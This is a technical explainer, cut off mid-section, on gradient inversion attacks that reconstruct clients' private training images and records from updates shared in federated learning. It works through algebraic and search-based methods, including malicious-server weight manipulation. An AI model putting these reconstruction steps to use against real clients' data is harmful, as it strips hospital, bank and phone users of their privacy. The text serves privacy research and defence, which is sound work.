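# Gradient leakage attacks: reconstructing training images from shared gradients, and measuring what the attack costs

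## Federated learning and who can see the gradients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold and do not hand over. A company that wants a better photo classifier can leave the photos on its users' phones. A central server sends the current model to the phones, each phone works out how the model should change to fit its own photos, and the server combines those changes into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and called the participants clients. A client can also be a hospital or a bank. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-device" systems, which typically draw 50 to 5,000 phones at a time from a population of a million or more, from "cross-silo" systems of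 2 to 100 organisations.

Clients keep their photos, but the model changes they send are computed from those photos. A gradient leakage attack, which many papers call "gradient inversion", reconstructs the private images from those changes. Researchers disagree about how dangerous such attacks are outside the laboratory, how to score them, and whether training is most vulnerable at the start. All of these disputes depend on exactly what clients send and who can see it.

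### What a client computes

A neural network that sorts photos into cats, dogs and birds uses its weights, often millions of numbers, to turn pixel values into three probabilities. Given a photo of a cat, a barely trained network might output 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for bird.

The loss is a single number that measures how bad that answer is. Image classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label $y$. Here the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. If the network had given "cat" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

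The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases while the others stay fixed. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and its gradient entry is 0.2. Increasing this weight would raise the loss, so training decreases it by the entry times a small number called the learning rate, $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the new weight is $0.50 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.48$. Doing this for every weight at once is one step of gradient descent. The entries depend on the photo and its label as well as on the weights, which is why a gradient can reveal the photo.

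Clients usually compute a gradient on a batch of a few to a few hundred photos rather than on one, averaging the loss over the batch. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the photos' individual gradients, so an attacker who obtains it gets a single list of numbers in which the contributions are not separated by photo.

In a training round, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server selects some clients, which download the current weights and a training program. Each client computes an update on its own data, and the server collects the updates and applies them to the shared model. A typical cross-device model needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. Any one phone will probably take part in only one of them, whereas a hospital in a cross-silo system can take part in all of them, which gives an attacker many more chances.

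### FedSGD and FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues describe two versions of what each client computes. Let $w_t$ be the shared weights at the start of round $t$, $F_k$ the average loss on client $k$'s data, $n_k$ the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ the total across the participating clients.

In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient on all its data as a single batch and sends it:

$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

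In FedAvg, each client trains for a while before it sends anything. It splits its data into batches of size $B$, goes through the data $E$ times, and after each batch $b$ changes its own copy of the weights. Only then does the server average the copies:

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b) \ \text{ (repeated)}, \qquad w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1} .$$

Each of those repeated changes is a local step, and a client takes $E n_k / B$ of them per round. FedAvg is designed to reduce communication, because phones compute quickly but have slow uploads. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD.

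Sending weights instead of a gradient looks like a modest privacy gain, but with one local step it is none. The server knows the weights it sent out and the weights it got back, and can rearrange the update rule:

$$\frac{w_t - w^k_{t+1}}{\eta} = g_k .$$

In the cat example, $(0.50 - 0.48)/0.1$ gives the original entry of 0.2. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds this conversion into the opening lines of its attack and treats sharing gradients and sharing weights as mathematically equivalent.

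The equivalence fails at the second local step. After $u$ steps the same division gives

$$\frac{w_t - w^k_{t+1}}{\eta} = \sum_{s=1}^{u} \nabla \ell(w^{k,s}; b_s),$$

where $w^{k,s}$ are the client's weights just before step $s$. This is a sum of gradients taken on different batches and, after the first one, at weights the server has never seen. A client with 600 images, batches of 50 and 20 passes over its data takes 240 steps, so the server receives 240 gradients added together. If the weights hardly moved along the way, the sum divided by 240 is still close to an ordinary gradient at $w_t$. If they moved a lot, it isn't. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey with experiments of its own, treat this as the main practical difference between the two protocols.

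The division also requires the learning rate $\eta$. Du and colleagues count local learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes among the details a server typically lacks. That seems to understate the information available to the server, at least in systems like the one Avent and colleagues describe, where the server itself distributes the training program. And after a single step of plain gradient descent, a wrong guess at $\eta$ only multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor. This preserves the proportions between entries, which are all that some attacks use.

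### Where an attacker can look

Most descriptions of federated learning assume that clients encrypt both their stored data and their messages, so someone tapping the network collects only ciphertext. Wei and Liu (2024) explain in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* that updates are still exposed at both ends, because the client must compute its update before encrypting it and the server must decrypt the update before averaging it. An eavesdropper therefore needs access to the client or the server to read an update.

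*Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) numbers the types of gradient leakage by where they occur, using the same scheme as *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021).

| Leak | Place | What the attacker obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The server, before it averages | The finished update of each client, separately |
| Type 1 | One client, after local training and before encryption | That client's finished update |
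| Type 2 | One client, during local training | The gradient of a single example, before the client uses it for a local step |

A type 0 attacker, who compromises the server, can collect updates from every client in every round, while a type 1 attacker, who compromises a phone, gets only that phone's update. The type 1 attacker does not need to find a stored gradient, because they can recover the update by subtracting consecutive model states, as the server does. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) lists this subtraction as the first source of leakage on a device.

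Type 2 is by far the easiest case to attack because the gradients have not yet been combined. It also rests on a somewhat fragile assumption. Wei and colleagues suppose that the intruder can read gradients from the client's memory during training but cannot reach the training data before the network processes it. As Wei and Liu point out, the photos are usually unencrypted in the same memory, and the intruder may be able to take them directly. A type 2 result is therefore most useful as a worst-case estimate of how much a gradient can reveal. Many laboratory attacks on one image and one gradient are effectively the same test, however their papers describe the server.

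Clients can also learn about each other's gradients, since they receive the new shared model. Suppose two hospitals with equally many scans run FedSGD. Each can compute $(w_t - w_{t+1})/\eta$, the average of the two gradients, then double it and subtract its own gradient to get exactly the other hospital's. With three or more participants, a client can recover only a mixture of the others' gradients. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) note in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that training without a server is worse in this respect, because participants pass gradients straight to their neighbours.

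The type 0 attack requires the server to see each client's individual update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates, prevents this.

### Passive and active attackers

An honest-but-curious, or passive, attacker follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) gives an unusually precise definition of such an attacker at the server. The server may store each user's update and work on it separately for as long as it likes, but it may not change the network's design to suit the attack or send out weights that differ from those of the model being trained. Clients cannot detect such an attack because it changes nothing they can observe.

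A passive server normally knows the following:

- the architecture, meaning how many layers the network has, of what kind, and how they connect;
- the exact weights it sent out that round;
- the update that came back;
- the size of the input images and the number of examples behind the update.

Du and colleagues call this basic information Level 0 and rank further information by how hard it is to obtain. Level 1 adds general knowledge about images, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Level 2 adds the distribution of the client's data, which a server might approximate with similar public photos. Level 3 adds the training settings discussed above. Level 4 adds batch-normalisation statistics, which are the averages and variances that some networks record for each batch. Clients don't have to send these statistics, though several well-known attacks use them. Labels are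 not on the list because an attacker can often work them out from the gradient.

Level 5 is the active attacker, a server that alters the model it sends so that the returned gradients reveal more. Papers differ in how much the server may alter. In *No More Guessing* (2026), it can change the weights but cannot add or rewire layers, and clients load the model without checking it. Other attacks insert a very large extra layer at the front of the network. Du and colleagues consider all of these assumptions too strong, because a client that inspects the model could detect the changes. *TIGER* (2026) makes the milder point that active attacks may be detectable when clients can audit the model or the protocol. Clients in a real system may not carry out such audits, and phone owners do not.

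Until recently, active attackers appeared far stronger than passive ones. Du and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a passive server using algebra alone could reconstruct only a single image, and only from a shallow network. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) have since recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 photographs from ImageNet by passively observing one FedSGD round. Their method needs a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit in it takes input from every pixel. Geiping and colleagues observe that image classifiers rarely begin with such a layer. Passive servers can therefore no longer be assumed to be weak attackers in general, but the result doesn't show that the usual image networks are equally exposed.

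### Why gradients seemed safe to share

McMahan and colleagues made the early case for privacy, arguing that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and "will generally contain much less", and that the server can discard it after use. The first claim is a theorem, but it sets only an upper limit, so an update could still contain nearly everything in the data. One of their own networks for handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights, so its gradient has over two thousand entries for every pixel of a 784-pixel image. They noted in a footnote that with some text models the non-zero gradient entries reveal exactly which words a user typed, and called dense image networks a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, warned that an honest-but-curious server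 could learn local data from gradients. The belief that gradients were safe to share persisted until 2019, when Zhu and colleagues recovered close copies of small training images by searching for inputs whose gradient matched the shared one. Their networks were untrained and modified to suit the method, so it was unclear whether the attack would work on ordinary trained networks. Geiping and colleagues reduced that doubt in 2020 by reconstructing recognisable full-size photographs from trained networks of a standard design, and by recovering several images from a gradient averaged over 100. The European Union (2025), in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, now warns against assuming that the data clients exchange is anonymous.

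### Three things called "iteration"

The literature uses "iteration" for three different counts. A training round is a cycle between server and clients. A local step is one weight update that a client makes on its own data before it shares anything. An attack iteration is one update of the attacker's guessed image. The attacker can make these updates long afterwards from a stored gradient, without changing the model's weights, and they all try to improve a guess about the same moment of training.

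Papers use the same words for steps of training and steps of the attack. Wei and colleagues use "local iterations", "iteration rounds" and "attack iterations" in their 2020 paper, and their 2023 paper gives the attack's stopping point in "rounds", for example 300, while also numbering the rounds of training. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards institute, and a British government partner, reproduces a figure by Zhu and colleagues in which images emerge from noise as a counter marked "Iters" climbs. The caption says that higher values mean data extracted later in the training process, but the counter tracks attack iterations. Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments on randomly initialised weights, so every column of the figure belongs to the same untrained network. Anyone who trusts the caption will conclude that leakage gets worse as training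 goes on, which is the opposite of what Du and colleagues found when they attacked models at different stages.

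## What the mathematics of a gradient gives away

Zhu and colleagues searched for the private image, but a single division can recover it from some gradients. Phong and colleagues had published this method, which works on a fully connected layer, two years earlier.

### One image

Each unit, or neuron, in a fully connected layer multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more trainable number, the bias. For neuron $j$ and input image $x$,

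$$z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i + b_j .$$

The later layers turn these sums into a prediction and then into the loss $\ell$. Let $\delta_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the neuron's error signal, the rate at which the loss rises as $z_j$ rises. Increasing the weight $W_{ji}$ by a tiny amount increases $z_j$ by $x_i$ times that amount, while increasing the bias increases $z_j$ by exactly that amount. Therefore

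$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ji}} = \delta_j\, x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_{ji}}{\partial \ell/\partial b_j}.$$

For a three-pixel image $x = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$ and a neuron with error signal $\delta_j = -0.3$, the client sends the weight gradient $(-0.06, -0.21, -0.15)$ and the bias gradient $-0.3$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers $x$. The attacker does not need to know the label or anything about the later layers, because they affect these gradients only through $\delta_j$, which cancels. An unknown learning rate also cancels.

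Every neuron with a non-zero error signal yields another copy of the image. Zhu and Blaschko (2020) point out in *R-GAP* that an attacker who receives noisy gradients can average these copies. Removing the biases from the network prevents this division but doesn't stop the leak, because an attacker can often work out $\delta_j$ from the layers that follow.

Geiping and colleagues generalized this in their Proposition 3.1. Suppose a network contains a fully connected layer with a bias, preceded only by fully connected layers, with or without biases. If, for each of these layers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output has at least one non-zero entry, the gradients determine the input uniquely. The proof works backwards from the layer with the bias. Dividing a row of that layer's weight gradient by the matching non-zero entry of its bias gradient gives the layer's input,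 which is the previous layer's output. The chain rule gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and dividing a row of the previous layer's weight gradient by the matching non-zero entry of this derivative gives the input one layer further back. The attacker repeats this until they recover the image.

The non-zero condition fails if the network already fits the image so well that the loss is flat, or if all the neurons in some layer are inactive for that image. Geiping and colleagues observe that the gradient of a real image is rarely zero throughout, even in a trained network. The requirement that only fully connected layers come first is far more restrictive for image classifiers. But many classifiers end in fully connected layers, so the division still recovers the input to those layers, which is a processed summary of the image.

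### Two images in one gradient

The proposition covers a single image. Suppose the client averages in a second image, $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$, for which the same neuron has error signal $0.1$. The second image's own weight gradient is $(0.09, 0.01, 0.04)$. The averages are

$$\text{weights: } (0.015,\,-0.10,\,-0.055), \qquad \text{bias: } -0.1,$$

and their ratio is $(-0.15,\,1.0,\,0.55)$. This is neither image. It equals $1.5$ times the first image minus $0.5$ times the second. The two multipliers are each image's share of the total error signal, so they always add up to one, but one of them can be negative.

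A negative pixel is impossible, so here the attacker can tell that the division failed, but other mixtures stay within the valid range and look like plausible data. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) gives the general rule that, for each neuron with a non-zero bias gradient, the ratio lies in the affine hull of the batch, which is the set of all mixtures whose multipliers add up to one. For two images, the affine hull is the straight line through them. A second neuron with different error signals gives another point on the line, which is enough to determine the line exactly. Even with points from a thousand neurons, the attacker still can't tell which two points on the line are the photographs.

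### Reading the label from a sign

Labels leak through the last layer by a similar argument. That layer produces one score per class, and the network converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With cross-entropy loss and correct label $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $k$ is

$$g_k = p_k - 1 \ \text{ if } k = y, \qquad g_k = p_k \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so $g_k$ is negative only for the correct class. For the cat photo with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for cat, dog and bird, $g$ is $(-0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$. The weight gradient for class $k$ is $g_k$ times the inputs to the last layer. If those inputs are non-negative, as they are after common activation functions, the label can be read from the signs of the rows.

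Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, ran this test 1,000 times on small, randomly initialised networks and got the label right every time. Zhu and colleagues' method, which searches for the label and the image together, was right 89.9 per cent of the time on handwritten digits and 79.1 per cent on a set of faces of 5,749 people. The sign rule holds for any weights at any stage of training.

Reading labels from signs depends on having the gradient of a single example, as Zhao and colleagues state. Consider a batch of two cat photos with the same probabilities as before. Their average is again $(-0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$, so an attacker can tell from the signs that a cat is present but not how many. Now add a dog photo with the same probabilities, whose values are $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$. The average over the three photos is about $(-0.47, 0.17, 0.30)$. The value for the dog class is now positive because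 the two cats outweigh the dog, so an attacker who relies on signs would miss the dog. Later methods estimate how often each label occurs in a batch, but as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note, they don't identify which image has which label.

### Counting equations for convolutional layers

Most image networks start with a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image and reuses the same weights at every position. The gradient entry for a filter weight is therefore a sum over all positions, even for a single photograph. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, identify this weight sharing as the reason the simple division fails.

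Zhu and Blaschko replace the division with a system of linear equations for each layer. The attacker works back from the last layer, so each layer's output and error signals are already known when the attacker reaches it. Each weight gives one equation, because its gradient entry is a known combination of the unknown inputs. Each output value gives another, because the layer computed it from the same inputs with known weights. If there are enough independent equations, the attacker solves for the input and moves to the previous layer.

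A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values. Suppose the first layer has 12 filters of 5 × 5 pixels over three colour channels, moving two pixels at a time. Its 900 weights and 16 × 16 × 12 = 3,072 outputs give 3,972 equations. Six filters give only 450 + 1,536 = 1,986 equations, fewer than the unknowns, so many different images satisfy them all.

Zhu and Blaschko summarise the count for layer $i$ in a rank analysis index,

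$$|x_i| - |W_i| - |z_i| - |\mathcal{V}_i| ,$$

the number of unknowns minus the equations from weights, outputs and "virtual" constraints. Virtual constraints arise when an earlier layer has more outputs than inputs. Its outputs then can't take arbitrary values, which restricts the input of the next layer. A positive index means that full recovery is impossible, and the layer with the largest index sets the limit for the whole network.

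The index predicted the results of search attacks well in a small test on five networks, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs. The average squared pixel error was about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ at an index of −484, about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at −208, 0.013 at 316, and near 0.06 for two networks at 405. Zhu and Blaschko could barely see a difference from the original at errors of $10^{-4}$ or below. The results also show that the total number of weights is a poor guide to risk, because surplus equations in later layers cannot make up for a shortage in the layers next to the image. The large gradient of McMahan and colleagues' digit network is therefore weak evidence of risk by itself.

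A designer can use this to weaken the attack. In ResNet-18, a common image network, Zhu and Blaschko removed the shortcut connection around the third block, where the count was critical. The error of a search attack rose almost threefold, but the network classified images as accurately as before. Removing the shortcut around the eighth block made no noticeable difference to the attack.

Their own equation-solving attack is less robust than the index. On a six-layer network with enough equations from weights and outputs, its error on CIFAR-10 was 0.010, compared with 0.050 for the search by Zhu and colleagues. When they narrowed one layer so that the count relied on virtual constraints, which the solver doesn't use, its error rose to 1.4 while the search stayed at 0.053. They also found that in a two-class network with ReLU-type activations, an image can have a "twin", a fainter copy with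 exactly the same gradient. A ReLU passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. Proposition 3.1 rules out such twins in fully connected networks with a bias, but elsewhere even a perfect gradient match can identify the wrong image.

Chen and Campbell refine both the equation count and the method of solving the equations. Since equations can duplicate one another, they count only the independent ones (the rank), and they weight each layer's shortfall by its position. They leave out virtual constraints, which they consider redundant if one solves all the layers jointly. Where a layer has many solutions, they use gradient matching to choose among them, whereas Zhu and Blaschko take the one with the smallest values. This noticeably improved reconstructions from networks with two to four convolutional layers. Both analyses deal with one image at a time, and Zhu and Blaschko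 leave batches as an open problem.

### The best possible guess

When many images fit the gradient, the attacker has to choose one. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, derive the best choice. They count a guess as a success if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of the true image, measured over all pixels, and look for the attacker with the highest chance of success. Given a shared gradient $g$, this Bayes-optimal attacker picks

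$$f(g) = \arg\max_{x_0} \int_{B(x_0,\delta)} p(g \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx ,$$

where $B(x_0,\delta)$ is the set of images within $\delta$ of the guess $x_0$. The factor $p(g \mid x)$ is the probability that the client sends $g$ when its image is $x$. If the client sends its true gradient, this probability is concentrated on a single value, and if the client adds noise, it spreads out. The factor $p(x)$ is the image prior, the probability that the client has such an image in the first place.

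Suppose the attacker has narrowed the choice to a clear photograph and a speckled pattern. The observed gradient is twice as likely if the training image was the pattern, but pictures like the photograph are a thousand times more common. The odds are therefore 500 to 1 in favor of the photograph.

No real attacker can compute the formula exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution of a client's images and the formula's integral is intractable. Balunović and colleagues approximate the integral by sampling a few points near the guess. If the only point is the guess itself, the attacker maximises $\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)$, and well-known attacks are versions of this with different assumptions.

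| Attack | Assumption about the gradient | Assumption about images |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Every image is equally likely |
| Geiping and colleagues | Its direction matters, not its length | Neighbouring pixels are similar |
| GradInversion, a 2021 attack on batches | Gaussian noise | Similar neighbours, small pixel values, and typical batch-normalisation statistics |

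The first row is easy to verify. Under Gaussian noise, $\log p(g \mid x)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between $g$ and the gradient of $x$. If every image is equally likely, $\log p(x)$ is also constant, so the best guess is the image whose gradient is closest to $g$. Zhu and colleagues search for this image.

In the experiments, the attacker who knew the true distribution did better than attackers who didn't, as the theory predicts. "Optimal" here refers only to success within a pixel distance, so a recognisable face shifted a few pixels to the left can count as a failure.

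### Separating a whole batch

Exact recovery of a batch is possible when a ReLU directly follows the fully connected layer. If neuron $j$ receives a negative sum for an image, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the neuron's weights don't affect the loss for that image, so the image contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch gives the neuron a positive sum, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that image exactly, however large the batch.

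With randomly initialised weights, an image might make about half the neurons fire. If each neuron fired for each image independently with probability one half, a given neuron would fire for exactly one image in a batch of 100 with probability about $10^{-28}$. An attacker would seem to have almost no chance of finding such a neuron, and until 2024 exact passive recovery of batches seemed infeasible.

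*SPEAR* (2024), an attack by Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, avoids the need for single-image neurons. For a batch of $b$ images, the weight gradient is a matrix product

$$G = E X^{\top},$$

where the columns of $X$ are the images and the columns of $E$ are their error signals. The rank of $G$ is at most $b$, so the attacker can read off the batch size. Standard algebra also splits $G$ into factors $L$ and $R$, and one unknown $b \times b$ matrix $Q$ links these to the private data through $E = LQ$ and $X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R$. For 20 colour photos of 224 × 224 pixels, this reduces about three million unknown pixel values to 400 unknown numbers.

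The attacker can then use the zeros in $E$ to find $Q$. Suppose the attacker picks 19 neurons at random and one of the 20 photos makes none of them fire. Those 19 zeros determine that photo's column of $Q$ up to a scale factor, which the bias gradient supplies. The chance of this is about $20/2^{19}$, or one in 26,000. The attacker can recognise a correct column because about half of the error signals it produces are zero, while a wrong column produces a mixture with very few zeros.

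*SPEAR* recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20 exactly, up to rounding, including ImageNet photos of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. It used no labels and no assumptions about what images look like. But the computation needed roughly doubles with each extra image. On a network 200 neurons wide, success fell from 99 per cent at 20 images to 63 per cent at 24, because more batches exceeded the limit of two billion picks. When an approximate reconstruction guided the picks, the attack recovered six of ten batches of 100 images on a network 2,000 neurons wide, and at least 97 of the 100 columns in each of the other four.

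The attack requires a fully connected layer with a ReLU and a batch smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of input values. If convolutional layers come first, it recovers only the inputs to the fully connected layer. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered these inputs for batches of 16 on a pretrained convolutional network, then used a search to reconstruct the photos approximately. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with an optimisation and can return part of a batch when it can't find all the columns. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 images for a layer 1,000 neurons wide and report that it fails at 150. *No More Guessing* reports batches of up to 200 for the two *SPEAR* attacks.

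The peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi uses neurons that fire for only one image. Real images don't make neurons fire independently, so even with random weights some neurons fire for only a few unusual images. Once the attacker recovers one image, they can subtract its contribution from the gradients of other neurons and recover more images. In the two-image example, suppose a different neuron fires only for the second image and yields $(0.9, 0.1, 0.4)$. The attacker runs this image through their own copy of the model and finds that it contributed $(0.045, 0.005, 0.02)$ to the first neuron's averaged weight gradient and $0.05$ to its bias gradient. Subtracting these leaves $(-0.03, -0.105, -0.075)$ and $-0.15$. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives $(0.2, 0.7, 0.5)$, the first image.

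The attack tests each candidate before subtracting it, because a wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step. It runs the candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the predicted bias gradient with the observed one. The two match only when the candidate is a genuine image, rather than a mixture, and the label is its true one. The test therefore also identifies the label, which avoids the problem with repeated labels.

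Peeling also overcomes a geometric limit. A neuron's firing boundary is a flat surface through the space of images, so no neuron can fire for only one image if that image is surrounded by the others. Removing the outer images exposes the inner ones. In one batch of 256, the attack removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stalled after 61 in total. Atypical pictures, often unusually dark ones, came out first, so people with the most unusual data lose their privacy soonest.

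The passive results come from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, random initial weights and one FedSGD round. They vary enormously with the data:

| Images | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Street-view house numbers | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
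| MNIST handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The near-complete recovery of ImageNet batches thus does not extend to images in general. Simple pictures can be harder to recover, the opposite of what one would expect from search attacks.

### When the server chooses the weights

An active server can create the single-image neurons it needs. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also test a server that changes the biases so that a few neurons fire for one image, many for two or three, and some for a large number. They take this distribution from error-correcting codes, where it keeps a similar peeling process going. For ImageNet batches of 300, changing the biases this way raised recovery from 12 to 98 per cent, and the server needed no sample of the client's data.

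*No More Guessing* gives all the neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Their firing boundaries are then parallel planes that cut the batch into slices. After the server rescales the gradients, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients contains only the images in the slice between them. If that slice holds one image, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it.

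The server can also check that a slice contains only one image. It sends the model again with new weights in the last layer, which changes every image's error signal. If the slice contains one image, its new gradient is still a multiple of the old one. With two images, the error signals change in different proportions, so the summed gradient points in a new direction and the server divides the slice further. On a client with 2,048 income records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and verified them all by round 12. An older slicing attack needed 20 rounds even when it was given the smallest gap between records. After four rounds, the older attack had produced almost 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell which were correct.

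The proof of this check assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The server must also know the range of each input value, and the client must load the altered weights and use the same records in every round. A hospital might meet the client's conditions, but a phone that takes part only once would not.

Both of these attacks need the data to enter a fully connected layer directly. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that begin with convolutional layers, without changing the architecture. The server applies the slicing idea to the fully connected layer deeper in the network and recovers each image's activations, the values that enter that layer. It must then reconstruct the image from these activations, about half of which the ReLUs have set to zero.

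For this attack, the server fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. A photograph is a sum of wave patterns, most of which contribute almost nothing, so the attack looks for the smallest set of patterns that would produce the observed activations. Gong and colleagues assume that clients normalise their images in the usual way. To separate the images, they also need either a specially set layer after the attacked one or the correct label of each recovered image.

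On a four-layer convolutional network and ImageNet batches of 32, *ARES* reached an average PSNR of about 105, compared with 19 for the best of the other attacks tested. PSNR is a logarithmic score of pixel accuracy, and higher is better. With batches of 256, *ARES* still reached 42. Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It bounds the mean squared error at about 0.25, which Gong and colleagues equate with a PSNR of at least 54. That conversion holds for pixel values from 0 to 255, but their analysis assumes inputs with a variance of one, and an error of 0.25 is large on that scale. The case for *ARES* therefore rests on its experiments, all of which used weights that a client could recognise as abnormal if it looked.

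## Experiments that search for an image with a matching gradient

The algebraic attacks need a fully connected layer next to the image, or weights that the server has set for the purpose. A passive attacker working against an ordinary convolutional network usually has neither and must search for the image instead. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can compute the gradient for any image. In gradient matching, it starts from a guess, compares the guess's gradient with the one the client sent, and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match.

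### Deep Leakage from Gradients, 2019

The attack by Zhu and colleagues recovers the image and its label together:

1. Fill a dummy image $x'$ and a list of class scores $y'$ with random numbers. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, which serve as a dummy label.
2. Run the dummy image through the model with the weights $W$ that the client used, and compute the dummy gradient $\nabla W'$.
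3. Measure the squared distance to the client's gradient, $D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2$.
4. Change $x'$ and $y'$ slightly in the direction that reduces $D$, leaving the weights alone.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 requires second derivatives. For example, if a picture has one pixel $x$, and a network has one weight $w = 1$ and loss $\tfrac12 (wx)^2$, the gradient with respect to the weight is $w x^2$. If the private pixel is 0.6, the client sends 0.36. An attacker who guesses 0.5 gets a gradient of 0.25, and the squared distance between the two gradients is 0.0121. To know which way to move the pixel, the attacker needs the rate at which the gradient changes with the pixel, which is $2wx = 1$ at this guess. This is a second derivative, taken first with respect to the weight and then with respect to the pixel. The slope of the squared distance is $2 \times (0.25 - 0.36) \times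 1 = -0.22$, so the attacker raises the pixel. With a step size of 0.5, the next guess is 0.61, close to the true value of 0.6.

A pixel of −0.6 would also give a gradient of 0.36, so a search that started from a negative value would end at −0.6 and recover the wrong image, even though the gradients matched exactly.

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so its second derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. They gave the same reason for removing strides, which make a convolutional filter skip pixels as it moves, but strides don't make a network less smooth. Removing them probably helped because the layers then produce more outputs, which by Zhu and Blaschko's count means more equations about the image.

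The other settings also favoured the attack. The network was a ResNet-56 with random weights. The search ran for 1,200 attack iterations with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent steps. The images were small and came from four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and faces.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error (MSE) between the reconstructed and original images stayed below 0.03 on all four datasets. An earlier method, which synthesised look-alike images with a generative network, had errors above 0.2. An MSE of 0.03 still means a typical deviation of 0.17 per pixel, which would be easy to see, so this limit alone doesn't show that the copies were near-perfect. However, the reconstructions look almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. Faces took more attack iterations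 than digits on plain backgrounds.

Batches made the search much slower. A batch of eight images can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all with the same average gradient, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this left the optimiser without a clear direction. They got the search to converge by updating one image at a time. Even so, the attack worked only for batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. Wei and colleagues later started the search from a patterned image instead of random noise, which mainly affects how many iterations the search takes.

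### Matching direction instead of distance, 2020

Geiping and colleagues kept the idea of gradient matching and changed nearly everything else. Their attack takes the label as known, since an attacker can usually work it out first, and solves

$$\min_{0 \le x_i \le 1} \left[\, 1 - \frac{g(x) \cdot g^*}{\lVert g(x)\rVert \, \lVert g^*\rVert} + \alpha\, \mathrm{TV}(x) \right].$$

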